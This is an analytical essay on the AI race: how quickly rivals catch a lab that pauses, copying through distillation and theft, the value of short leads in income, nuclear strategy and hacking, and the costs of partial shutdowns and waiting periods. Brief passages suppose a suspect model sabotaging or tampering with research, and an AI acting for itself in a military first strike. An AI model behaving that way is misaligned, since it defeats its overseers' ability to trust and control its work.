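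Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, down from 9 percent a month earlier. Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) says about 3 percent. Leading models scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025, so 3 percent is four or five points. Epoch AI reports that the leader has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, even a 3 percent gap would be about four months of progress.

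The leading American labs are closer to each other. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 150. At a pace of 14 points a year, those gaps put OpenAI less than two months behind Google and Anthropic about three and a half months behind. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. A year later, Anthropic led on Artificial Analysis's index.

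### What passes from leader to follower

Some of what a follower learns from the leader is public. Researchers posted nearly 45,000 AI papers on the main public server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021, according to Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute. The basic design of today's language models and the method of training them on human feedback spread through papers. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep their newest methods secret, so papers probably help a follower least with the last few months of the leader's work.

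Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. This probably matters a lot between American companies and less between countries. Dotterrer cites figures showing that China's share of top AI researchers rose from 11 to 28 percent between 2019 and 2022, while researchers moved between countries less often. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's roughly 200 authors had studied in China, and almost half had studied only there.

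Open weights mostly help followers keep up with one another. Developers can study open-weight models and train them further, and other Chinese labs built on DeepSeek-R1 within months. But the leading American labs do not release the weights of their best models, and the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. The weights also do not include full instructions for making a better model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the recipe for its training data.

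Distillation lets a follower learn from models whose weights it does not have. According to the CFR discussion, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data it took illicitly from American labs, using banned American chips in Thailand. The chips would have sped up Moonshot's own research, so they are not evidence of copying. Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks it does better on tests than in practical work.

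The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking. A follower can distil only the abilities that the leader lets customers use, and Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners. But GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in cyber tasks than overall. War on the Rocks says it would be difficult to work out how much of China's catch-up in general comes from distillation. It argues that Chinese labs have too little compute for the trial and error needed to discover the newest abilities from scratch.

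There is even less public evidence about theft, because a successful thief has no reason to announce it and the victim may never find out. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a report for an advocacy institute, describes a coordinated effort that includes both direct theft of American technology and distillation. If a follower stole the leader's newest model, it would close most of the gap in a day. Thieves also have more time when the leader has stopped, because the same model remains its best for longer.

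### Catching a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats all these channels as one. Each month the follower gains *a* points from its own research and closes a share *d* of the gap by copying. If the gap is G points, then

follower's speed = a + d × G

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. The follower's own research removes the same number of points each month, while copying removes the same fraction of what is left and so slows down. If G is now the gap on the day the leader stopped, the gap *t* months later is

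(G + a/d) × e^(−d × t) − a/d

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Solving for *t* gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + d × G/a) ÷ d

The term d × G/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research on the day the leader stops. If it is 4, the follower was making four fifths of its progress by copying.

In race A, the follower is six points and six months behind and gains a point a month. If 0.2 of that point comes from its own research and 0.8 from copying, then *d* is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and the follower catches up in ln(5) ÷ 0.13, or about 12 months. A follower that gained the whole point from its own research would catch up in six months.

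| Months after the leader stops | Gap if the follower copies nothing | Gap if it starts by copying 80 percent | Monthly gain of the copying follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points | 6 points | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 points | 3.5 points | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.9 points | 0.45 |
| 9 | Follower ahead | 0.8 points | 0.30 |
| 12 | Follower ahead | 0 | 0.20 |

A follower that relies on copying takes twice as long to catch up, but most of the extra time comes at the end. In the first three months it closes 41 percent of the gap, compared with 50 percent for a follower that copies nothing. A leader that stops for three months therefore loses a similar share of its lead either way, and whether the follower relies on copying becomes important only if the leader stops for longer.

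Catching up with a leader that has stopped takes longer here than the calendar lag, because the lag was measured while the leader was still advancing. The follower took six months to reach the leader's old position while the leader kept producing new things to copy. In Gan's formula, the catch-up time is 1.4 times the lag if the follower gets half of its progress by copying, twice the lag at 80 percent and three times at 94 percent.

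### Where the twelve months come from

Gan's 12-month catch-up time is based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, which also proposed a lag of four to eight months. Gan took six months as the lag and worked out how much copying would make both figures true. The simple formula gives 80 percent. The full model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research, gives 81 percent at the start, with copying closing 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

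The 81 percent is therefore not independent evidence for the 12 months. It is also sensitive to the judgements behind it. With the same catch-up time, a lag of four months would imply 94 percent copying, and a lag of eight months would imply 58 percent. If the AI Futures Project had guessed a catch-up time of eight months for a six-month lag, the simple formula would give about 45 percent.

Estimates of Chinese compute give some reason to doubt the 12 months. At the same level of capability, the follower in Gan's scenario does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which is the speed it would have with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. But Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese lab has about 29 percent of its American counterpart's compute, which would give the follower a little over half the leader's speed.

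The next table uses Gan's equations for a follower that is six months behind and copies nothing. In this calculation, compute doubles every six months, and both labs devote the same share of it to research.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 4.4 months |
| 50 percent | 6.0 months |
| 29 percent | 7.6 months |
| 20 percent | 8.7 months |

With equal compute, the follower needs less than six months to catch up because compute keeps growing. With 29 percent of the leader's compute, which is Parrack's figure, it needs 7.6 months, or 8.5 if compute doubles every nine months. Any copying would shorten that time. The last row matches the five-to-one American advantage that the AI Futures Project discusses in *Why America Wins*, though that ratio is between countries.

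Seven or eight months therefore looks like a better estimate than 12 of how long a Chinese lab six months behind would take to catch up. Twelve months could still be right if Chinese labs are much worse at original research than their compute suggests and have kept up mainly by copying.

American rivals have less to copy from each other and more similar amounts of compute, so the top row is a better guide for them. By the same equations, a lab two months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in about 1.8 months if the leader stopped. A leading American company that stopped for three months would probably lose first place unless its rivals stopped too.

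A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by making itself harder to copy. In Gan's main scenario, halving the rate of copying increases the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter increases it to 13.5. Better security would delay a follower less if the follower already relied mostly on its own research.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

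A leader that slows down instead of stopping may never lose first place. If it advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap moves towards

(v − a) ÷ d

The follower stays behind as long as the leader advances faster than the follower could through its own research alone. Copying can bring the follower close to the leader but not past it.

Suppose the leader in race A drops to half speed, and the follower initially gets 80 percent of its progress from copying. The gap shrinks from six points and levels off at about 2.25. If the leader instead drops to a tenth of its old speed, it advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, and the follower passes it after about 16 months.

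A leader that slows to half speed still loses some of its lead. If it later has to stop completely, the follower will close a gap of 2.25 points in a little under seven months instead of 12. A developer that slows down for years and then finds a dangerous model would have less time to deal with it.

In Gan's calibration, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by devoting 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it devotes 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These figures are low because the follower in the calibration does very little research. With Parrack's estimate of Chinese compute, the leader would have to use about 14 percent to stay ahead.

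### Whether slowing at home slows China

The AI Futures Project's argument that an American slowdown would also slow China fits these equations. In the example where the leader drops to half speed, the follower eventually does too, but only because it has caught up most of the way and has less left to copy. By then the leader has lost part of its lead. If the follower copied nothing, it would not slow down at all.

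*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, considers whether the United States could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty, if Chinese labs mostly follow American models. It also suggests that American labs could hold back their public models while continuing their internal research, which would leave Chinese labs less to distil without using up the lead. Theft could undermine this, and the approach would not give researchers the slower progress that people who want to pace the frontier are asking for.

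The essay admits that all this is speculation. It notes that Chinese labs have pioneered several techniques that American labs now use, which suggests they would keep making progress without American models. It proposes measuring how much of each new Chinese model's ability comes from the public abilities of American ones. Nobody has published a reliable figure, and the Chinese labs, which have the best data, have little reason to publish one.

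If the lag grew soon after American companies blocked distillation, that would be partial evidence that copying matters. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. But Ahmed names export controls as a cause as well as the crackdown on distillation, and a shortage of chips would slow Chinese labs' own research at the same time. A fair test would have to compare labs whose supply of chips had not changed.

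An actual stop by American labs would be a better test, but it would have to last a long time. Suppose the best Chinese model is seven points behind on Epoch AI's index and has been gaining 14 points a year. The table shows its gains after every American lab stops.

| Period after the stop | Gain if China copies nothing | Gain if it starts by copying 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
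| First six months | 7 points | 4.8 points |
| Next six months | 7 points | 2.2 points |

The difference after three months is too small to detect, because Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.2 alone runs from 149 to 157. After a year, though, the two cases would look very different. The AI Futures Project would be right if Chinese models slowed sharply as they approached the American level while China's compute kept growing and its labs were still trying to advance, and wrong if the models caught up and kept improving at their old speed.

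Chinese progress would probably slow later than the equations imply, because Chinese labs could spend the first months distilling American models already on sale. If a partial shutdown let customers keep using the suspect model, Chinese labs could copy that model too. Even without this delay, a three-month stop would reduce Chinese progress during those months by only about 18 percent if copying had accounted for 80 percent of the labs' progress before the stop.

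## What being first is worth

A leader that stops for three months may lose first place, especially to a rival with as much compute. How much that matters depends on what first place brings and how long a developer or country has to hold it to benefit. The time needed differs for income, military power and hacking.

### When an economic lead feeds itself

Technological leads have usually faded as rivals copied the leader and invested in catching up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, examines when a lead in AGI would also fade and when it would keep growing. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens by itself, faster than the follower can respond. The lead is in income, and Sytsma does not assume that the richer side could force others to obey it.

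Sytsma models a leader and a follower, with gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Imitation and catch-up investment tend to close these gaps. The lead grows anyway if one of three processes is strong enough:

1. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, so a gap in quality widens by itself.
2. In a development flywheel, wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and people then use the improved AI even more widely.
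3. In a hardware moat, the leader spends its income from AI on more chips and data centres, which allow wider use and more learning from that use. Anthropic's case for a durable American lead relies on something similar.

The flywheel makes a lead grow if

β × ρ > λx × λz

Here λx and λz are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would change on their own, and both are negative if the gaps tend to shrink. β is how much a gap in use adds to the gap in quality, and ρ is how much a gap in quality adds to the gap in use. If both gaps would shrink by 20 percent a year on their own, the right-hand side is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead grows. With β and ρ at 0.1, it is 0.01 and the lead disappears.

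For the hardware moat, the condition is

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

where λh is the rate for the hardware gap and μ is how much a gap in income adds to it. If all the gaps would shrink by 20 percent a year and μ is 0.1, the highest value Sytsma considers, then β has to be above 0.2. An intelligence explosion requires only that λx be positive.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing these values at random from wide ranges, and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. With values in the middle of these ranges, a three-month head start makes the leader's AI about 13 percent better than the follower's. The table shows the results after 20 years, averaged over economies that invest quickly and those that invest slowly.

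| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader has at least 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 percent | 36 percent | 42 percent |
| 6 months | 21 percent | 30 percent | 49 percent |
| 12 months | 20 percent | 29 percent | 51 percent |
| 24 months | 21 percent | 19 percent | 60 percent |

In simulations where the lead grows but stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A longer head start makes extreme dominance more common, but the lead fades in about a fifth of the simulations whatever the head start's length. The head start needed depends on the strength of the feedback, with three months being enough when it is strong and even two years too short when it is weak.

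The length matters so little because a growing lead compounds. If the logarithm of the income ratio grows by a quarter every year, a leader that starts with half the lead reaches any given ratio about three years later. In this model, a leader that lost half its lead in a shutdown would still become dominant, but later. If it lost its whole lead, its rival could gain the compounding advantage. But a developer that stopped only its research would keep its chips and most of its customers, which also count towards the lead.

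The percentages in the table are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. That range, −0.30 to 0.50, built an intelligence explosion into more than 60 percent of the simulations. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 were in that group. Only about one in eighteen of the simulations without an intelligence explosion reached that gap.

The upper limit of 0.50 also comes from a calculation in which only the leader has AI that automates AI research. If the follower is a few months behind, that would be true for a few months, not twenty years. After that, the follower gets the same acceleration, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars. The results therefore apply better to a leader that keeps automated research to itself for years than to one that is briefly ahead.

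Sytsma also assumes that the leader can use its AI reliably, and leaves out loss of control. A developer that shuts down a suspect model doubts that it can rely on that model. If the model would have sabotaged the work, continuing to use it might not have produced the economic gains in the simulations.

Even in the simulations, dominance takes years. A shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the typical time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some cases take only three, and about 14.5 years without one. A follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich, then took strong measures to restrict the leader's hardware and research, still avoided the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of the cases with one.

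### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic once gave up a possible head start of a few months. In the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, it finished training its first Claude chatbot. According to Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei chose to keep testing it for safety rather than release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later, in November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, as NDTV reports, which was between three and four months after ChatGPT.

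Perrigo wrote in 2024 that Anthropic's decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", but did not give a calculation. Amodei has acknowledged a clear business cost. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months" before the race began.

Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI on some measures. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. By August, International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026) reported that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was ahead of OpenAI's. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) cited a figure of $40 billion for OpenAI. It also reported that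 investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI.

At the August rate, Anthropic took in more than $5 billion a month, so if the 2022 delay cost it several billion dollars, it could later take in as much in about a month. The money was worth far more to Anthropic as a small startup than it would be now, but losing it did not keep the company out of the race.

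OpenAI may still benefit from having been first with a popular chatbot. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) points to OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue. Anthropic's growth, by contrast, slowed in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and from developers who build its models into their own software. A few months' head start may have helped OpenAI keep the market that ChatGPT created, but it did not stop Anthropic from winning the business and developer market.

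Learning from what ChatGPT's early users did should also have given OpenAI a development flywheel. Any such effect was too weak to keep the company ahead in revenue for four years.

The case is more encouraging for a developer that withholds a product than for one that stops research, because Anthropic delayed its sales while its researchers kept working and could train better models. This is also only one case, and a company that ran out of money after a similar delay would be much less well known.

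### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test on July 16, 1945 to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949, which is much longer than any AI developer's lead. Yet this monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. During those years, Soviet-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

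As late as 1948, the United States had fewer than 100 atomic bombs, most about as powerful as those that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Relatively slow bombers would have had to carry them past the new jet fighters, and it is not clear that enough would have got through to cripple a large industrial country.

American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

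The shortage of weapons only partly carries over to AI. Each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium, but a developer can copy a finished model quickly and run it on any suitable chips it has. A cyberattack also doesn't need a bomber. A lead in hacking could therefore take effect much sooner than a lead in bombs did.

Drones, sensors and missile interceptors are more like the bombs, because someone has to build them. If AI made weapons research ten times as fast, five months could bring as many new designs as the four years of the monopoly. But factories would still have only five months to produce them.

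Dominance is harder today because China and Russia can answer a nuclear attack in kind, which the Soviet Union could not do until 1949. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force concessions on matters Russia considers vital, because Russia could threaten nuclear escalation. A decisive economic advantage would face the same limit.

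### A first strike that nobody can rehearse

To remove this limit, the leader would have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways to do this in the same interview. A country could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks the rival's leaders would use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left.

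Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in an ocean of tens of millions of square miles, and radar barely works in seawater. AI might help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side could mislead it with decoys or recordings of submarines. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the attack a disaster.

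Requiring complete success makes the odds much worse. Suppose a rival has ten submarines and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 60 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.5 percent chance against each.

The attacker would also need to trust those figures. It can run simulations and exercises, but it can't test a first strike, or a full malware attack on the command network, against the real target without starting the war. Lalwani doubts that if an AI system told a president where all of China's nuclear weapons were, the president would believe it without question, let alone act on it.

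AI may be more useful against missile launchers that move by road. Satellites and other sources already collect more data than analysts can study, and AI is well suited to recognising vehicles in large sets of images. Defenders can respond cheaply, for example by covering roads with netting, adding decoys or driving the launchers faster. The most plausible route of attack may be through the command networks. Better targeting doesn't threaten a bunker hundreds of metres underground, but the computers that connect it to the weapons may still be vulnerable.

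How long a lead would have to last to matter depends on how fast the other side adapts. Winter-Levy thinks that if AI advances faster than a rival can respond, the rival's weapons could be vulnerable for dangerous periods. The rival might not notice this vulnerability, because the leader could get better at analysing existing satellite images without any visible change. It would notice a new missile defence system or a large network of ocean sensors, and would have time to prepare.

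This is the best argument that a lead of a few months could matter militarily in a fast takeoff. But before the rival adapted, the leader's armed forces would have to test the new methods, change their plans and coordinate an operation with almost no room for error. Winter-Levy expects these steps to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. A few months therefore look too short for a cautious government to attempt a first strike. A reckless government, or an AI acting for itself, might accept worse odds.

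### Seven months ahead in hacking

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, is a more direct test of a short lead. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also judged it a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly.

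To attack a program, a hacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

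Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, widely used software that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

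The companies that took part still got useful work done. The security firm Palo Alto Networks said Mythos Preview and other leading models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to elite human researchers. The model was also better than earlier ones at showing which flaws an attacker could exploit, so engineers knew what to fix first.

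It is harder to say when rivals matched Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of it, which led some people to think OpenAI and Anthropic were level. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version, which Epoch AI still considered well ahead in June, two months after the announcement. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would have reached the same level in about August, four months after Anthropic. The ranges around both estimates are wide enough that the true lead could have been close to zero or nearly a year.

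China probably needed longer to match Mythos, given its usual lag. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox don't prove that China has caught up, because the model worked from patches, which is easier than finding flaws unaided. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts that Mythos's abilities will spread beyond Anthropic and the United States. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also predicts that China will develop comparable technology, but says such a model could widen the gap between countries "overnight".

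Seven months is a long time in this field. IAPS reports a British government estimate that AI's cyber abilities double every four months, which would make a model seven months ahead more than three times as capable. A government could use that lead to do a lot of damage or steal a lot of information. But each attack risks revealing the flaw it uses, and the advantage shrinks as defenders repair their systems and get similar models.

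Defenders can benefit for longer, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after rivals catch up. They need enough time to find the worst flaws and get the repairs to users before attackers have an equally good model. If Anthropic had shut Mythos Preview down completely for three months starting in April, it would have used up most of a four-month lead, and its partners would not have started their repairs until July. A partial shutdown that left defensive work running would have avoided much of this delay.

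### Two discoveries, months apart at most

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had independently made similar discoveries of mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to secure online data. Their researchers made the discoveries in secret "in recent months", while testing models that neither company had released. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

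A country that alone knew how to exploit such a weakness might be able to read other countries' messages or impersonate trusted systems until they changed their cryptography, which could take years. American and British authorities had aimed to finish the change by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The country would have got the full benefit only if it had kept its discovery secret, and nobody else had made it, for about four years.

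Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that they told the American government, and that on December 2 the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027. The advantage began to shrink as soon as the warning went out, even though the methods remained secret.

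The companies have not said when each made its discovery or whether they found the same weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell how long either had its discovery to itself. The discoveries suggest that a lead between close rivals lasts months at most. Because both companies are American and at the front of the field, the discoveries are weaker evidence of how long a follower further behind would need to catch up.

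The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in that argument, but their own experience supports part of it. If either had paused, the other would probably have found weaknesses anyway, so the pause would have delayed the first company's discovery without preventing the danger.

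Some of the benefit does not depend on being first. The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A country that discovered a weakness a year after its rival could still read whatever it had recorded before its targets upgraded their encryption. Timing matters more for live systems. If Chinese labs' unreleased models are three to eight months behind American ones, as their released models seem to be, they could find the same weaknesses by about the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own vulnerable cryptography by then, but many other organisations may not have.

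## What a temporary partial shutdown costs in months

A developer that stops its research for three months may finish less than three months late. If it keeps adding chips during the stop, it works faster when it resumes. If it stops only part of its research, it also makes some progress in the meantime.

### A three-month stop while compute grows

The takeoff model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* can be used to estimate the delay. As in Gan's other papers, research speed is the AI's research productivity times the square root of research compute, and takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. The calculated delays illustrate how a stop works, but nobody has measured them in a real lab.

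In the model, productivity depends only on how capable the lab's AI is, and a stop doesn't make the AI less capable. The lab therefore needs the same total amount of research to finish takeoff, whenever it does the work. One unit is the amount of research the lab's compute supports in a month at the start of takeoff. The lab's pace rises to two units a month after a year and 2.8 after 18 months, for a total of about 31.7 units over the whole takeoff.

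Suppose the lab stops all capability research for the first three months:

1. It misses about 3.3 units of research.
2. It still has 3.3 units left to do at month 18, when it would otherwise have finished.
3. By then it does about 2.9 units a month, so it needs another 1.1 months.

If it stops at month 15 instead, it misses 7.8 units, because it has much more compute by then. Making them up at about three units a month takes 2.6 months. The same stop delays it more than twice as long near the end of takeoff as at the start.

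A lab that keeps some of its research going loses less. A quarter of the usual compute supports half the usual speed. For any three-month stop, the delay in months is

12 × log₂(1 + 0.189 × (1 − √c) × 2^(−r/12))

Here c is the share of usual research compute that the lab keeps, and r is the number of months of takeoff remaining when the stop began. The 0.189 is the growth in the square root of compute over three months.

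| Research compute kept for three months | Research speed | Delay if the stop begins at month 0 | Delay if it begins at month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.1 months | 2.6 months |
| A quarter | 50 percent | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Half | 71 percent | 0.3 months | 0.8 months |

These figures are delays to the end of takeoff. The next improvement after a full stop still arrives three months late, and the lab then makes up the time gradually. If the stop comes at the start of takeoff, the lab reaches its original month-6 level about 2.2 months late and its original month-12 level about 1.6 months late. A rival could overtake it in the meantime.

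If nobody stops, a follower that begins takeoff six months after the leader, has half the leader's compute and copies nothing finishes six months after the leader. A three-month stop reduces the leader's final lead to 4.9 months if it comes at the start and to 3.4 months if it comes at month 15. A follower with as much compute as the leader would finish only 2.4 months behind if nobody stopped. It would win by about six days if the leader stopped completely at month 15, but would lose by a month if the leader kept a quarter of its research compute running.

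### What the lab does with the extra chips

The leader makes up time only if it puts its additional chips into capability research. After three months it has 41 percent more compute than when it stopped. It could instead follow its original schedule exactly three months late, using 35 percent of its compute for capability research rather than 50, which would free the other 15 percent for safety research. A developer that stopped because it distrusted its AI might prefer this.

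A lab that makes up time also moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster than planned. Gan considers a 12-month stop at the start of takeoff in which researchers learn nothing about safety. By the same equations, this stop delays the end by only 5.2 months. It also lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab spends less time operating each later model. The same stop would raise the risk if it began after month 12.8, because the lab would then spend a year with a model that was already dangerous.

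This result assumes that training a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurrying makes mistakes more likely, catching up could cancel the benefit. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that chips left unused during an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended.

### When a stop costs more

The estimate of 1.1 months depends most on growth in compute. If compute doubled every nine months and takeoff still lasted 18 months, the early stop would delay the lab by 1.5 months and the late one by 2.7. If the lab added no chips during the stop, it would resume where it left off and finish three months late.

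Losing staff would also lengthen the delay, especially for the early stop. If so many researchers left for competitors that the lab's research was 10 percent slower after it resumed, the early stop would set the lab back 2.2 months instead of 1.1, because it would work more slowly for nearly the whole takeoff. The late stop would set it back 2.8 months instead of 2.6.

Losing customers has a similar effect if it leaves the lab with less money for chips. With a fifth less compute, research would be about a tenth slower. The risk of losing customers is small if the lab stops only its research, since it can keep serving them and even use some of the idle chips to do so, but much larger if it stops serving them too.

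In Gan's optimal plan for meeting both a monthly limit on risk and a 12-month limit on delay, the lab does only safety research for the first 7.5 months. By Gan's measure, customers lose about half the value of the lab's services over two years. In the model, they are still there when the service returns, but real customers could switch to a competitor permanently.

The estimate could also be too high. Researchers can think, read and plan during a stop, and might return with better experiments. A developer that stopped for good reasons might avoid building on work that a misbehaving model had sabotaged.

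### Withdrawing only the newest model

A lab that distrusts its newest model can keep its chips running and use the previous model for research. It then loses only the extra help the newest model would have given.

In Gan's model, a three-month-old AI model does research 93 percent as fast as the newest one at the start of takeoff, but only 63 percent as fast at month 15, near the end. If the lab goes back to the older AI model for three months while it continues training new ones, the delay is about four days at the start and about 1.3 months at month 15. These estimates assume the lab can trust what it trained in the meantime. If it suspects the withdrawn AI model had already tampered with the research, it may have to repeat some of the work.

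A permanent waiting period causes a longer delay than a single withdrawal. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days.

The delay is longer than one wait because the rule applies to every new model. Researchers use an older model while the first new one waits, so the next model arrives later, and its own wait then delays the one after it. The effect grows as AI does more of the research. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. So most of the delay beyond the first two months comes after AI has taken over the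 research.

According to Gould and Bostock, the delay isn't longer because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically assumes that AI, once it is improving itself, will need six more generations of Claude to reach critical abilities. If all research stopped for 14 days in each generation, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate.

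Gan's equations give a total delay of about 2.6 months for a permanent two-month wait, compared with four months in the AI Futures Project's model. In both, the total delay is longer than the wait, but they differ in how much the newest AI matters. To delay takeoff by a year in Gan's scenario, a lab would have to use AI models that were 21 months old.

### What counts as waiting

For these figures, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. If a company could make many small improvements and use each one immediately, the rule would delay it less. Lifland calls the assumption generous and describes the figures as medians of wide ranges.

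The length of the delay also depends on when the waiting period starts. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) discusses whether the wait should start with the first checkpoint, the last one or any that is similar enough to the final model. If it started with an early checkpoint, much of the wait could pass before training finished.

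annawang would let the company continue training the model while it waited, but not use it for anything except safety testing. Blocking further training would delay progress more. It would also encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let improved methods build up that the company could apply all at once when training resumed.

The group behind these estimates expects a fast takeoff soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If progress is slower, a two-month-old model will be closer to the newest one, and waiting will set developers back less. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose the policy.

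### Cutting research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving chips from capability research to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research.

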